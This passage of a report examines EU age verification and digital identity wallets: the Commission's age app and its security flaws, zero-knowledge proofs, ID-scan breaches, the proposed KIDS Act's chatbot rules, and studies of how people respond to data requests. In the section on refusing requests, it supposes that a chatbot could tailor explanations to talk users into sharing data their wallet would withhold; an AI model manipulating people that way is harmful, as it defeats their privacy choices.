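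If Alice had a ChatGPT account for three years before switching to anonymous access, OpenAI may still have those chats to compare with each new session. Pham and colleagues found that older comparison data worked less well, so she may become harder to identify as the chats age. Someone who had always used anonymous access would have left no such archive. Alice could ask OpenAI to delete her chats, and could delete her forum posts too, but Desai and colleagues note that deleting a text does not remove it from models already trained on it.

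## Age verification in practice

The European Union wants everyone living there to be able to prove their age with a phone by the end of 2026. Its specification now calls for a zero-knowledge proof, which would tell a chatbot company almost nothing about a user except that they are an adult, but the software does not yet meet it. Websites in many countries already check ages with documents and face scans, and the law may next require chatbots to check ages too.

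### From prototype to deadline

The European Commission released a prototype age verification app in July 2025, together with guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues DSA guidance on protecting children online*, the guidelines recommend age verification for adult content and for other platforms that pose high risks to minors. The Commission calls its design a blueprint because it expects each country to build its own version from a shared specification and open-source code.

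The app on Alice's phone reads her passport's chip, checks the signatures on it and compares her face with the photo. It then requests a credential from an issuer confirming that she is over 18, which she can show to websites. The issuer receives her date of birth, but the image of her face and the rest of the passport data stay on the phone.

On 15 April 2026, von der Leyen announced that the app was technically ready and compared it to shops asking people who buy alcohol for proof of age (Euronews, 2026). Critics reported security flaws within hours. Two weeks later, the Commission again described the app as "ready for deployment", but also asked countries to have independent third parties check its security (European Commission, *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026). "Ready" meant that governments could start adapting the code, not that Alice could install a finished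 app.

The same day, in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026), the European Commission asked member states to submit plans by 30 June and to offer an age verification solution by 31 December 2026. They can offer it as a separate app, as part of a national identity wallet, or both. By default, the solution should give websites only a true or false answer about the user's age, and it should have safeguards against tracking, including zero-knowledge proofs.

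An EU recommendation is not binding, so a country that misses the date breaks no law. The DSA does not fill the gap because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification* points out, none of its articles specifically mentions a minimum age.

In August 2026 the European Commission revised the specification to make zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory way to show a credential, with a plain credential as the fallback, according to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. The earlier wording, which EDRi criticised, said only that apps "should" support the proofs. How much privacy users have will still depend on how often apps use the fallback, and websites will decide that if they can get a plain credential just by not supporting the proofs.

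As of mid-November, the European Commission listed seven of the EU's 27 member states as piloting the solution in their national wallets "before making it available": France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland. Other countries were still working on theirs. At the start of December, the Commission had not announced a service that everyone could use.

National courts may also insist on better safeguards. In August 2026 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law barring under-15s from social media. One of its reasons, Inside Privacy reports, was that the law lacked the safeguards needed to protect privacy during the age checks it would have required. A government that wants such a ban now has a legal reason to settle how the checks work before passing it.

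### Whether the flaws exposed data or let people cheat

A flaw in an age-verification app can let a child pass as an adult, or it can reveal something about the user. Only the second kind helps a manipulator. The clearest account of both is Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken tomorrow*, an analysis of the published code. Yivi makes a rival wallet and recommends it to governments in the same article, so it has a reason to stress the faults. But the code is public, so anyone can check the main findings.

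The most serious flaw Yivi found is in the age check. The app examines the passport on the user's phone and sends the issuer only the result. Because the issuer receives no evidence that the examination took place, someone who controls the phone's software could get a genuine credential with a false age. Yivi traces this to a conflict in the specification, which requires that the app send the issuer no personal information but also that the issuer verify the user's age to a high standard before issuing anything.

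This flaw would not expose Alice's data, but it could harm her privacy later if websites stop trusting the app and go back to asking for passports.

The version of the app that Yivi examined had a privacy flaw because it showed websites the credential itself, in the mdoc format with salted hashes. To stop websites from matching a user's visits, the app fetched 30 copies of the credential at a time and discarded each after one use. After the 30th, the user had to scan their passport again, so someone who proved their age three times a day would need to rescan it every ten days.

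Zero-knowledge proofs would fix this, and the developers later added them using Google's Longfellow library. But Yivi found that the proofs were switched on only in a demonstration build of the Android app. The official software for websites had no code to check them, so websites using it could not have accepted a proof even from the demonstration build.

The August revision may have changed this, because countries that follow it must include the proofs. Yivi's findings are about the Commission's reference code, but the pilots run in national wallets, which may differ from it. The Commission lists the pilots without specifying which use the proofs. The requirement will not be put into practice until a country releases an app with the proofs on by default and websites can check them.

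### Closing one gap by opening another

To address cheating, the revision also requires the issuer to verify the app's integrity before issuing a credential. Yivi had already argued that such a check would not be enough, because it shows that the app is genuine but not that it scanned a passport. Still, a genuine app would normally scan one, so the check should make cheating harder. How much harder depends on whether the check also protects the date of birth on its way to the issuer.

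Such checks can themselves reduce privacy. If a country used Google's standard tool for them, Google would learn when someone used the age app and on which device, and could link this to their Google account. Apple's equivalent reveals less. People who use versions of Android without Google's services could not pass Google's check.

Yivi prefers that the phone send the issuer the signed passport data. The issuer could then verify the signatures itself, and a modified app could not forge them. But the issuer would also see the holder's name, nationality, date of birth and document number. Yivi recommends that the issuer keep only the date of birth and delete the rest immediately.

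That is a sound way to stop cheating, and Yivi describes it as a trade-off. Alice would have to trust the issuer to delete her data, a promise that cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary. Still, it is better for one supervised issuer to see her passport once than for every website to ask for it. The chatbot company would learn no more about her than before.

Yivi's wallet shows that unlinkability is practical. According to Yivi, people use the wallet every day in Dutch healthcare, government and education, and it has offered zero-knowledge proofs since its earliest releases. It relies on Idemix, a system based on Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's credentials. The EU's caution about complexity was therefore more about getting many countries, phones and websites to adopt a system quickly than about whether such proofs work.

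### Google Wallet

Google has been working on the same proofs outside the EU project. In April 2025 it announced that it was building them into Google Wallet, its app for payment cards and identity documents, and named the dating app Bumble as a partner.

Google controls the wallet and much of the software on Android phones, so it can enable the proofs for many people at once, without waiting for 27 governments to build apps. However, a partnership is weak evidence that people use the proofs. A count of completed proofs would show whether people choose this method when a website also offers a selfie or a document upload.

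The example is also limited because the partner is a dating app, which has good reasons to check who its members are. Anyone who has already shared their name and photos gains little from an unlinkable age proof, so an anonymous chatbot would be a better test.

### Documents and faces

Elsewhere, laws requiring age checks came before the wallets. *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026) reports that age assurance, the general term for establishing someone's age online, is now a legal duty in the UK, the EU, Australia and some US states. Methods include checking documents, analysing faces, estimating age from behaviour and asking users how old they are. After the UK's rules on harmful content took effect in July 2025, the AVPA reported five million more checks a day. The figure comes from the industry's own trade body, but even a fraction of it would be far more than the seven pilots are likely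 to produce.

Face scans don't require a passport but are less certain. Software can tell a 50-year-old from a child much more easily than an 18-year-old from a 17-year-old. Regulators accept false positive rates of 3 to 10 percent, according to Rijo. If a false positive means passing someone who is too young, between 30 and 100 of every 1,000 children who tried would get through. A service can let fewer children through by passing only people who look well over the age limit, for example over 25. Alice, who is 24, might then have to upload her passport.

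Uploaded documents are valuable to thieves. In September 2026, Masnick's *age assurance* described a breach at an identity verification company that had exposed 153 million scans of driving licences. The hackers had been receiving a live feed of the company's scans for more than a year. On the day the breach became public, the database grew by another 400,000 records, a rate that would produce about 146 million in a year, close to the total.

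Many companies offer prompt deletion as a safeguard, as Persona does for OpenAI's checks. Deletion prevents a later hacker from finding an archive of old scans, but it would not stop a hacker with access to the live feed from copying each scan as it arrives.

Masnick concludes that no age verification is safe. The breach is strong evidence against collecting scans of documents, but the company verified identities in general, so the 153 million cannot all come from age checks for websites. In a closer example, the chat platform Discord said in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had been appealing decisions about their age. Neither case is evidence that an attribute proof is unsafe, because a website that accepts one never receives the user's licence. The risk moves to the issuer, which may hold the records it used to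 create the credential.

A stolen licence would help a criminal impersonate Alice and might help a persuader match her to other records, but it contains little that would make an argument more convincing. The main reasons to replace document uploads are therefore to reduce the risk of fraud and identification.

### The proposal to check ages for chatbots

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would bring AI services into this system. *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents the law as a way to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, lists AI companions and general chatbots among the services it would cover, along with social networks, video platforms, games and app stores. Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, reports that the Commission sees the EU's identity wallets as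 the long-term way to check ages.

The EU KIDS Act still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states to become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The Commission is collecting comments on it (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*).

Most of the attention has gone to social media. Children under 13 generally could not have accounts, those aged 13 and 14 could have limited ones under parental control, and from 15 they could open their own. Chatbots have no such minimum age. According to Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Article 14 would let children under 13 use chatbots if their parents allowed and controlled it.

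Galissaire reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. The results give reason to doubt parental control. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 percent said they used general AI tools at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26 percent. Some 16 percent of this age group regularly used AI companions, although most of these services bar under-13s in their terms. Asking users for their age evidently does not keep many children out. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14 percent said they confided in it, and what they confide is the kind of personal data a manipulator would value most.

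The proposal would require chatbot companies to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. By default, companies could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations unless safety required it, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). The Commission reasons that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

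This would restrict one of the most useful sources of personal data for a persuader, which an age proof cannot do. But it is a rule about use, and a child cannot see whether the company follows it. The safety exception also requires some memory. In Roeingh's example, a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, and a chatbot that kept no record of them could miss vital context the next morning. A company that keeps conversations for that purpose could later use them for something else.

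### How proving her age could cost Alice some protection

Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that these duties would apply to every user unless the company had established through age assurance that the user was over 18. If Alice, an adult, did not prove her age, the chatbot company would have to treat her as a minor, and by default it could not use her earlier conversations. Oddly, proving that she was over 18 would remove this restriction.

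Even if the cryptography worked perfectly and the proof revealed only about 0.3 bits about her identity, proving her age would mean that the company could use months of what she had told it. Someone worried about manipulation might do better not to prove her age, if she could do without the adult version of the service.

Companies would also have a reason to ask everyone for proof of age. Many adults like a chatbot that remembers them, and a company that sells advertising may want to use those memories. Although the duty is written to protect children, a company could most easily avoid its costs by getting as many adults as possible to verify their age. How much privacy those adults lose would depend on the method the company chooses.

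According to Galissaire, the proposal has a chapter on when a service must verify age and when an estimate is enough. It would also let companies skip the check for existing social media accounts if they were already highly certain that the owner was over 15. Dreyer gives the age of the account and a stored credit card as examples of acceptable evidence. This spares people a new check, but it favours services that already hold such records over those that deliberately collected nothing and would have to check their users' ages.

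In August 2026 the EU placed ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, under its strictest digital safety rules, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

### What an AI service learns under each method

The checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe on their help pages do not yet use wallet proofs. OpenAI relies on age estimates, selfies and ID photos, while Anthropic relies on physical IDs. Anthropic's check establishes identity, so a proof that Alice is over 18 would not satisfy it, even if her wallet could produce one.

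| Method | What the AI service learns | Who else handles her data |
|---|---|---|
| Typing in a date of birth | A date, which may be false | Nobody |
| Estimate from behaviour | A guess about her age, based on her use of the service | Nobody, if the service makes the estimate itself |
| Selfie through a checking company | An estimate of her age | The checking company sees her face |
| ID upload through a checking company | At OpenAI, her date of birth or an estimate of her age | The checking company sees the document |
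| Single-use EU credential without a zero-knowledge proof | That she is over 18, plus a signature the issuer could recognise | The issuer gets her date of birth, and can trace the visit if the service shares its records |
| EU credential with a zero-knowledge proof | That she is over 18, and possibly which country issued the credential | The issuer gets her date of birth but cannot trace the visit from the proof |

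Persona, which checks users' ages for OpenAI, already keeps their passports from OpenAI. Replacing the passport upload with a zero-knowledge proof would therefore withhold little more from OpenAI than a date of birth. It would reduce the risk of theft more at Persona, which would no longer receive any data worth stealing.

Estimating age from behaviour is the only method in the table that uses what people talk about, though it looks least intrusive because Alice does not have to do anything. In its April recommendation, the European Commission wrote that age checks should not give platforms additional means to identify, locate, profile or track people. OpenAI could reply that it already has the conversations and is only using them for one more purpose. But having to guess ages gives a company a reason to keep analysing conversations, which it would not have if it accepted a proof of age.

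OpenAI has promised to stop making these estimates once a user verifies her age. If it accepted a zero-knowledge proof, Alice could verify her age without sending Persona a selfie or her ID.

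## Digital identity wallets in practice

The European Digital Identity Wallet is a larger project than the EU's age app, which proves one fact about its user. The wallet is a phone app that holds many official documents, such as an identity card, a driving licence and a diploma, and can show any part of them to a bank, a shop or a chatbot company. EU law requires every member state to offer one by 24 December 2026, but most will miss that date. The first wallets will rely on salted hashes, which give the weakest privacy of the three methods for selective disclosure.

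### What the law requires

Article 5a of the revised eIDAS regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires wallets to let users share their data "while ensuring that selective disclosure of data is possible". Using a wallet is voluntary, and services may not disadvantage people without one.

Paragraph 16(a) of the article forbids a design that lets issuers "or any other party" obtain data they could use to track, link or correlate a user's activity, unless the user explicitly authorises it. Point (b) is softer, requiring the system to "enable privacy preserving techniques" that make uses unlinkable (the published English text misprints the term as "unlikeability") when a service does not need to identify the person. A wallet could arguably satisfy point (b) by offering unlinkable proofs as an extra, but a credential that its issuer can recognise is harder to reconcile with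 point (a).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024) also requires wallets to create a different pseudonym for each service that asks for one. If Alice logged in to a chatbot with a pseudonym, the company would recognise her at every visit without learning her name, and the wine shop could not match its pseudonym for her to the chatbot's. Article 5b of the eIDAS regulation forbids services from refusing pseudonyms unless the law requires them to identify the user.

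Alice could use this right to remove her name from her chatbot account, but the company could still link months of her conversations, which are more useful to a persuader than her name.

The deadlines run from 24 December 2024, when the first set of detailed rules took effect. Countries have 24 months from then to offer a wallet. Three groups of services must accept them:

- Public bodies that require electronic identification for an online service.
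- Private companies, such as banks and telecoms firms, that the law or a contract obliges to check users with two separate factors. They have until 24 December 2027, and small firms are exempt.
- Very large online platforms that require users to log in. They must accept a wallet if the user asks, and may request only the minimum data needed.

Most chatbot companies fall into none of these groups, so they don't have to accept wallets and can keep asking for passport photos. ChatGPT may be an exception. In August, the EU placed it under its strictest digital safety rules, which cover very large platforms and very large search engines, but the duty to accept wallets mentions only platforms.

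### Registering to ask for data

A company that wants to use wallets must first register in its own country and declare which data it will request. Article 5b forbids it from requesting any other data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) requires countries to publish these registers online, in a form that software can read, from 24 December 2026. A privacy group could then search for every company that asks for a full date of birth and identify those that only need to know whether someone is over 18.

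Zingg and colleagues describe wallets that reject any request for data beyond what a company has registered, but the 2025 regulation doesn't require this. Under the regulation, countries "may" have certificates issued that list the data each company has registered to request. Where a country does so, its wallets must tell users when a request exceeds the list, but they don't have to refuse it. A user who wants to open an account quickly may well agree anyway.

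Registrars check that a company's details are accurate and genuine, but the regulation's list of checks does not include whether the company needs the data. A registrar can suspend a company that asks for more data than it registered to request, but must first weigh the disruption that suspension would cause. The preamble also lists failing to minimise requests as an example of a breach that could justify suspension, so a determined registrar would have some power over a company that registered to request more data than it needs.

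Each wallet keeps a log of every transaction, including failed ones, with the time, the company and the types of data involved. Alice can use the log to ask a company to erase her data or to report a suspicious request. The wallet's provider may read it only with her prior consent. An AI agent with access to her wallet might be able to read the log and see every service to which she has proved anything.

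### The position in early December 2026

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote in a draft certification scheme that in early 2026 "no EUDI Wallet has been deployed or certified". Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reported this, and also that ENISA expected no security standard for the wallets by the end of the year.

Tests at a European Commission event in late 2025 had already suggested delays. Only 11 member states brought wallets. Participants' products worked with each other in 74 percent of 570 tests, and with the Commission's reference software in 44 percent of 101 tests. The event's report rated France, Germany and Austria well prepared.

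Some countries have since launched wallet apps. Liang (2026) reported in September, in *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout*, that Romania had introduced ROWallet. Two weeks later, Euronews reported in *EU digital wallet* (2026) that three countries had delivered a wallet and that it expected the other 24 to miss the deadline.

These counts depend on what qualifies as a wallet. *Enabling SSI-Compliant Use of EUDI Wallet Credentials through Trusted Execution Environment* (Sitouah, Bruschi and De Cillis, 2026) reports that Italy's government app, IO, already stored digital driving licences, health cards and European disability cards in January, with the same legal value as the physical cards. ENISA's statement about the same period implies that the agency did not count IO as a deployed EU wallet.

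In April, Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development planned to introduce a first version of its digital identity wallet in December. At the start of December, Gatis Ozols, a deputy state secretary at the ministry, said the launch would come in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Latvia was still preparing its regulations and the purchase of the software. Ozols said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still developing the certification requirements. In July, The Portugal News' *European Digital Identity Wallet set to launch in 2027* (2026) had already reported a 2027 launch.

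ENISA's statement is therefore out of date on deployment, but certification is unfinished. Countries can use national certification schemes for anything a European scheme does not yet cover. The eIDAS regulation requires the Commission to publish a list of certified wallets, which will measure progress better than the number of launches.

Latvia's plan also shows which wallet features people are likely to get first. The initial version would identify users and let them sign documents, while age verification was listed as a future use. That order is wrong for someone who wants to withhold data, because full identification reveals the most.

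### Single-use copies

The wallets store credentials as SD-JWT or mdoc files, which use salted hashes and ordinary signatures. A repeated signature would let services match Alice's visits, so her wallet collects a batch of copies of each credential and uses each copy once. In Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups warned that the safeguards were not ready and that the system could make Europeans easier to track.

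Whether they are right depends on who does the tracking. The EDPS separates four cases: services that compare records, an issuer acting alone, whoever manages the cancellation of credentials, and an issuer working with a service. Single-use copies of a credential prevent services from tracking its holder by comparing records. An issuer acting alone doesn't see the credential being used, because the wallet sends it directly to the service.

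If a service had to ask whether each credential had been cancelled, whoever answered could learn where people used them. The EU rules allow a published list instead. Each credential contains a position in the list, which the service looks up to see whether the credential is still valid. But the position can also identify the credential, so each copy needs a different position. Credentials that last no more than 24 hours don't need a list.

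An issuer and a service that work together can still trace a visit. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)* that an identifying value from a service can also reach the issuer through the cancellation system.

*Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (Rufini and Visconti, 2026) reports that the Commission's technical design for the wallet, the Architecture and Reference Framework (ARF), acknowledges that salted hashes cannot fully remove this risk and relies on audits and organisational measures to deter it. Alice therefore depends on a promise, as she does when Persona promises to delete her passport.

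The gap matters less than it appears for protection against commercial persuasion. An advertiser would want to match Alice's visits to different companies, and single-use copies prevent that as long as she reveals nothing else that identifies her. The ministry that issued her identity card has little reason to market loans to her. But private organisations can also issue some credentials, and an issuer that sold advertising would have a reason to pay services for their records.

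The copies also require many signatures and keys. If 10 million people each use a credential three times a day, the issuer must produce 30 million signatures a day, or about 350 every second, and each copy needs its own key in the wallet. Bormann and Lehmann point out that besides batches of personal documents, wallets need batches of the certificates they show issuers to attest to their software and hardware.

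The July 2026 amendment to the wallet rules lets providers simplify part of this by having a wallet reuse the same cancellation number each time it contacts a particular issuer. According to a note in the European Commission's rules, the wallet provider can then see how many issuers a person deals with, and how often. This happens when Alice collects documents, not when she shows them, but even a list of issuers could be sensitive if one were a clinic.

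### Why better proofs spread slowly

Moro argues that the wallets don't use anonymous credentials partly because the systems around a credential developed alongside signatures that anyone can recognise again, and changing one part of those systems means changing many others. In Moro's view, neither indifference to privacy nor obstruction by powerful companies fully explains their absence.

Certification, like hardware, delays the adoption of new proof systems in wallets. Assessors know what evidence to expect for an ordinary signature, but a new proof system requires them to judge complicated mathematics and code, so a developer who chooses one has to work harder for the same approval.

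Companies also want someone to hold responsible when a transaction goes wrong. They can use a traceable credential to find the person who cheated and pass on the loss, but if the credential is untraceable, they may have to bear the loss themselves or buy insurance. Fraud departments also object to unlinkable proofs, because their software looks for the same key or identifier turning up in suspicious places, and these proofs remove that signal. Banks must also reconcile privacy law, which requires them to collect less data, with anti-money-laundering law, which requires them to identify customers and keep records.

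These are good reasons for a bank to want a traceable credential, but much weaker ones for an age check, where the site has no loan to recover and no legal need for a name. Moro's account therefore helps explain why the EU chose one cautious design for every use, but it does less to justify that design for chatbots.

Moro scored the three methods on how well they would fit the EU wallet. A higher score is better in every row.

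| | Salted hashes | BBS and similar signatures | Proofs over ordinary signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low to medium | High | High |
| Fit with phones and networks | High | Medium to high | Low to medium |
| Fit with existing identity systems | High | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of cancelling credentials | High | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Fit with regulation and certification | Medium to high | Low to medium | Low to medium |

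Moro based these scores on technical documents and published measurements, without interviews or data from working wallets, so they are an informed judgement.

The delay is partly financial, because issuers, wallet providers and services pay for the changes while users gain the privacy. Moro expects public subsidies and fees from services to fund the wallets, with no role for advertising. If Moro is right, wallet providers will have little commercial reason to want linkable credentials, and the main obstacles will be cost and habit.

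Moro recommends keeping salted-hash credentials as the base and adding proofs such as Longfellow for particular uses, starting with age checks. If those work well, other services might follow. The revised age verification specification takes the same approach.

### The German case for anonymous credentials

Bormann works at SPRIND, a German federal innovation agency, and Lehmann at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. They argue that anonymous credentials would make the wallet simpler to run as well as more private. One reusable credential would replace each batch, so issuers would sign less and wallets would manage fewer keys.

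They give two reasons why the EU has not adopted them yet. Identity documents at the highest security level may use only methods on ENISA's approved list, and a wallet must tie each such document to a secure chip that supports only ECDSA.

They address the hardware problem by having the chip sign only one random number with its secret key, using ECDSA as it does now. The phone's ordinary processor then builds the proof around that signature without handling the secret key. The proof software therefore needs standards and approval, but the phone doesn't need a new chip.

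The Commission has draft specifications for both families of proofs, and Bormann and Lehmann expect them to be candidates for a second version of the wallet. Their slides describe the first version as a mismatch between the law's goal ("lets fly to the moon") and the technology the ARF requires ("but you must use a car").

They expect hiding the signature to help most with age proofs, which are also the only thing most chatbots would have a reason to request. It achieves little when someone opens a bank account, because she has to reveal her identity anyway. Introducing it gradually therefore makes more sense than waiting until the whole wallet can change.

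### When people combine their credentials

Single-use copies also make it easier to cheat by presenting documents that belong to different people. For example, a car rental company may ask for an identity card and a driving licence, and needs to know that both belong to the same customer. The wallet gives every copy a new key, so the company can't use the keys to check this.

Rufini and Visconti showed that two people can exploit this by pooling their credentials. In their example, Alice has an identity card but no degree, Bob has a degree, and the service accepts the two documents as one person's. The method worked on two Android phones against the Commission's unmodified reference software. All the credentials and signatures were genuine, and both owners had to take part.

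Using one key for all of Alice's credentials would stop this, but services could then match all her visits. A service could instead demand her name from both documents, but that would identify her. Rufini and Visconti propose that the issuer, when it supplies credentials, check that a set of keys belongs to the same secure chip and certify this in an extra credential. Alice later reveals only the keys she needs to link. In their tests, checking the additional signature took the service about 0.42 milliseconds.

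The fix preserves unlinkability between services and uses existing wallet formats. It does not protect against collusion between an issuer and a service, and it depends on issuers agreeing to offer the extra credential.

A chatbot that asks only for proof that a user is over 18 does not have this problem, because the user shows only one credential. A medical chatbot for doctors might ask for both proof of identity and a professional licence. Until a fix becomes standard, the easiest option for that chatbot is to ask for a name, so the flaw could lead to more users being identified even though it doesn't expose anyone's data itself.

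### Wallets outside the EU scheme

Yivi's zero-knowledge proofs are in everyday use in the Netherlands, which is consistent with Moro's argument that issuers, wallets and services must all adopt such a method together. Yivi's partners did so, each for a limited purpose. Persuading 27 governments and their suppliers to do the same is a much larger task.

Mobile driving licences, which some US states issue, are closer to the EU wallet because they use the mdoc format. According to the EDPS, that format was designed for face-to-face checks, with the phone held near a reader. A 2024 standard extended it to websites. This matters for privacy because a website can store every signature it receives and compare them automatically, whereas a barman checking a licence rarely keeps the signature.

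### The move to post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could forge the wallet's ECDSA signatures, so governments will eventually have to replace them. They are still building wallets that use ECDSA, and the rules as amended in July 2026 require it for the certificates that authenticate a wallet and its keys.

Moro sees the replacement as a reason to favour proofs that check ordinary signatures instead of BBS. Issuers would switch to a new signature and developers would rewrite the circuit that checks it, but the rest of the privacy layer could stay. With BBS, governments might pay for new equipment and then have to replace the whole method a few years later.

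Bormann and Lehmann are less worried about building something temporary. They think post-quantum anonymous credentials need more research, and that working systems would give researchers a concrete target. They also want standards bodies and chip makers to start planning for these credentials now, so that the next generation of secure chips does not repeat today's problem. Their argument is persuasive for the parts that would survive the move to post-quantum credentials, such as data formats and the way wallets communicate with services, but weaker for expensive signing hardware.

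## What stops people from using selective disclosure

A wallet protects Alice only if she uses it and refuses excessive requests. Older studies found that many people didn't realise an age proof hides their date of birth. In a newer study, people accepted about one in seven requests for documents that the website had no good reason to see.

### What people think a website receives

*Evoking Comprehensive Mental Models of Anonymous Credentials* (Wästlund, Angulo and Fischer-Hübner, 2012), part of the EU privacy research project PrimeLife, tested three ways of showing online shoppers what an anonymous credential sends. One design showed a passport or driving licence with parts cut out or blacked out. Of the 35 people who tried it, 30 thought the shop had received more data than it had. A plain list of attributes worked better, with 16 of 48 people making that mistake. But some people who saw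 the list thought their data travelled through the police or the road authority, and that these agencies could track what they bought.

In the third design, 29 people bought an e-book for adults from an imitation Amazon website. The screen put together a new card, "for this purchase only", with the buyer's name and whether she was over 18. Nineteen people understood that the shop received only this information. Another six thought it also received a postal address but nothing else, probably because shops normally need one. But only 10 of the 29 understood that they had proved nothing about their age except that they were over 18. Sixteen thought they had revealed their age, date of birth or personal identity number.

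These were small tests of mock-ups, but they identify a real obstacle. If Alice thinks an age proof reveals as much as her passport, she has no reason to prefer the proof.

In *The Users’ Mental Models’ Effect on their Comprehension of Anonymous Credentials*, Wästlund and Fischer-Hübner (2011) found that the card pictures made people overestimate what they had disclosed, while the attribute list made them more likely to underestimate it. Underestimating is worse for privacy because it leads people to share things they meant to keep back.

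Students who used a working system made both mistakes. At the University of Patras in Greece, they stored anonymous credentials on smart cards and used them to evaluate a course, which the system allowed only if they had attended at least half the lectures. Benenson, Girard and Krontiris questioned 30 of them for *User Acceptance Factors for Anonymous Credentials*, all of whom had heard an introductory lecture on the technology. Half knew that the card had not sent their student number, and only a third knew that it had not sent the number of lectures they had attended. Most wrongly believed that the credentials hid their IP address, a belief that could lead someone to tell an "anonymous" chatbot more than they otherwise would.

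The students' intention to use the system again was most closely related to how useful they found it for evaluating courses. It had no measurable connection with how well they understood the system. Thirty students are too few to rule out a modest effect of understanding, but the result suggests that privacy alone will not persuade people to use a wallet.

People were also more willing to use such credentials when a website described them in simple language, according to two randomised trials in *Simply tell me how* (Crowder, Price and Groß, 2024). The 812 participants were representative of the UK population, and each saw one version of a website offering the credentials. The trials measured what people intended to do after reading a web page, so actual use could be much lower.

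A site that asks for very little data can arouse suspicion. Korir, Parkin and Dunphy had 30 people in the UK and US use a prototype wallet to open an account at an invented bank (*An Empirical Study of a Decentralized Identity Wallet*, 2022). One participant said that a bank that didn't want a driving licence or social security number "seems too convenient". People have learned to expect serious services to demand documents, so a service that stops demanding them may look like a fraud.

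Others would rather give up some privacy in a familiar way than trust a promise they cannot check. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) reports interviews with 23 people about credentials that prove someone is human, including for use with AI chatbots. One participant had heard of a scheme that scans people's irises and preferred to stay with email or traditional checks, because "I know what they are keeping". Nearly two thirds of the participants had a background in technology, so unfamiliarity with computers does not explain such doubts.

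### Refusing, trimming or accepting a request

If Alice does use a wallet, websites may ask it for more than they need. To study how people respond, Zingg and colleagues asked 1,035 people in Germany, France and Italy which of 14 official documents they would show to various websites. About 20 percent would show an official ID to a news site, 38 percent to a social network and 9 percent to a search engine.

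The team then showed simulated requests to another 1,002 people in the EU, who had to accept or reject each one. Some requests that almost nobody in the survey had said they would grant proved surprisingly successful:

| Unjustified request | Would disclose, according to the survey | Accepted the simulated request |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, from LinkedIn | About 0% | About 31% |
| Diploma, from an online pharmacy | About 2% | About 29% |
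| Visa, from a paediatric service | About 4% | About 24% |

These are among the worst cases. On average, people without help accepted about 15 percent of unjustified requests.

The researchers left selective disclosure out to keep the study simple, so participants could not reduce what a website asked for. The study therefore cannot show whether Alice would cut a request for her whole ID down to "over 18". The situations were also invented, so people may have agreed to share more because no real data was at stake, or less because no website could turn them away for refusing. None of the 17 types of website was a chatbot, which may have more influence over someone who already confides in it.

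Some people agreed to share a credential because they misunderstood what it did. About a third would give an online shop a credential confirming their bank account, and some of them wrongly thought it could make a payment. A dishonest site could choose its name or wording to encourage such mistakes.

When websites gave a detailed reason for an unjustified request, acceptance also rose, from about 16 to 22 percent. The explanations in the study were fixed texts. A chatbot could write a different one for each person and answer objections, so it might persuade people to share data that the wallet was supposed to withhold, though the study did not test this.

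Researcher Henk Marsman spoke at an identity conference about the risk of sharing too much from EU wallets, Biometric Update (2025) reported. He expects people to tire of requests as they have tired of cookie banners. If a site hurries people, "they will just hit the button", he said in the talk, which the analyst firm KuppingerCole published. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which people often accepted dialogs without understanding them, and others in which repeated warnings lost their effect.

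The cookie evidence is only an analogy for wallets. A cookie banner interrupts someone who wants to read a page and asks about data she never sees, while a wallet request names a document she knows. The two will become more alike if websites start asking for proofs at every visit. Marsman also describes a risk that cookie banners don't have, which is that people may trust whoever sends a request because the wallet itself comes from the government.

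Pilot projects have so far revealed more about the technology than about its users. MyData (2026) describes an ethics guide from a Dutch pilot, which warns that convenient wallets may lead people to share more than necessary. This warning is not a measured result. POTENTIAL, a large European pilot, completed more than 1,000 successful transactions in areas such as banking and prescriptions, according to the Luxembourg government's *POTENTIAL Pilot Concludes, Setting the Stage for Europe's Digital Identity Wallets*. The count measures whether the systems worked but doesn't show whether anyone refused a request.

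### Phones, papers and delays

The EU's age app doesn't always require a passport. According to PPC Land (2026), people can also prove their age with a national electronic ID, through an app such as their bank's, or in person at a place such as a post office. The number of people without formal identification, 850 million or roughly one in ten worldwide, is therefore a poor guide to how many people the app would exclude.

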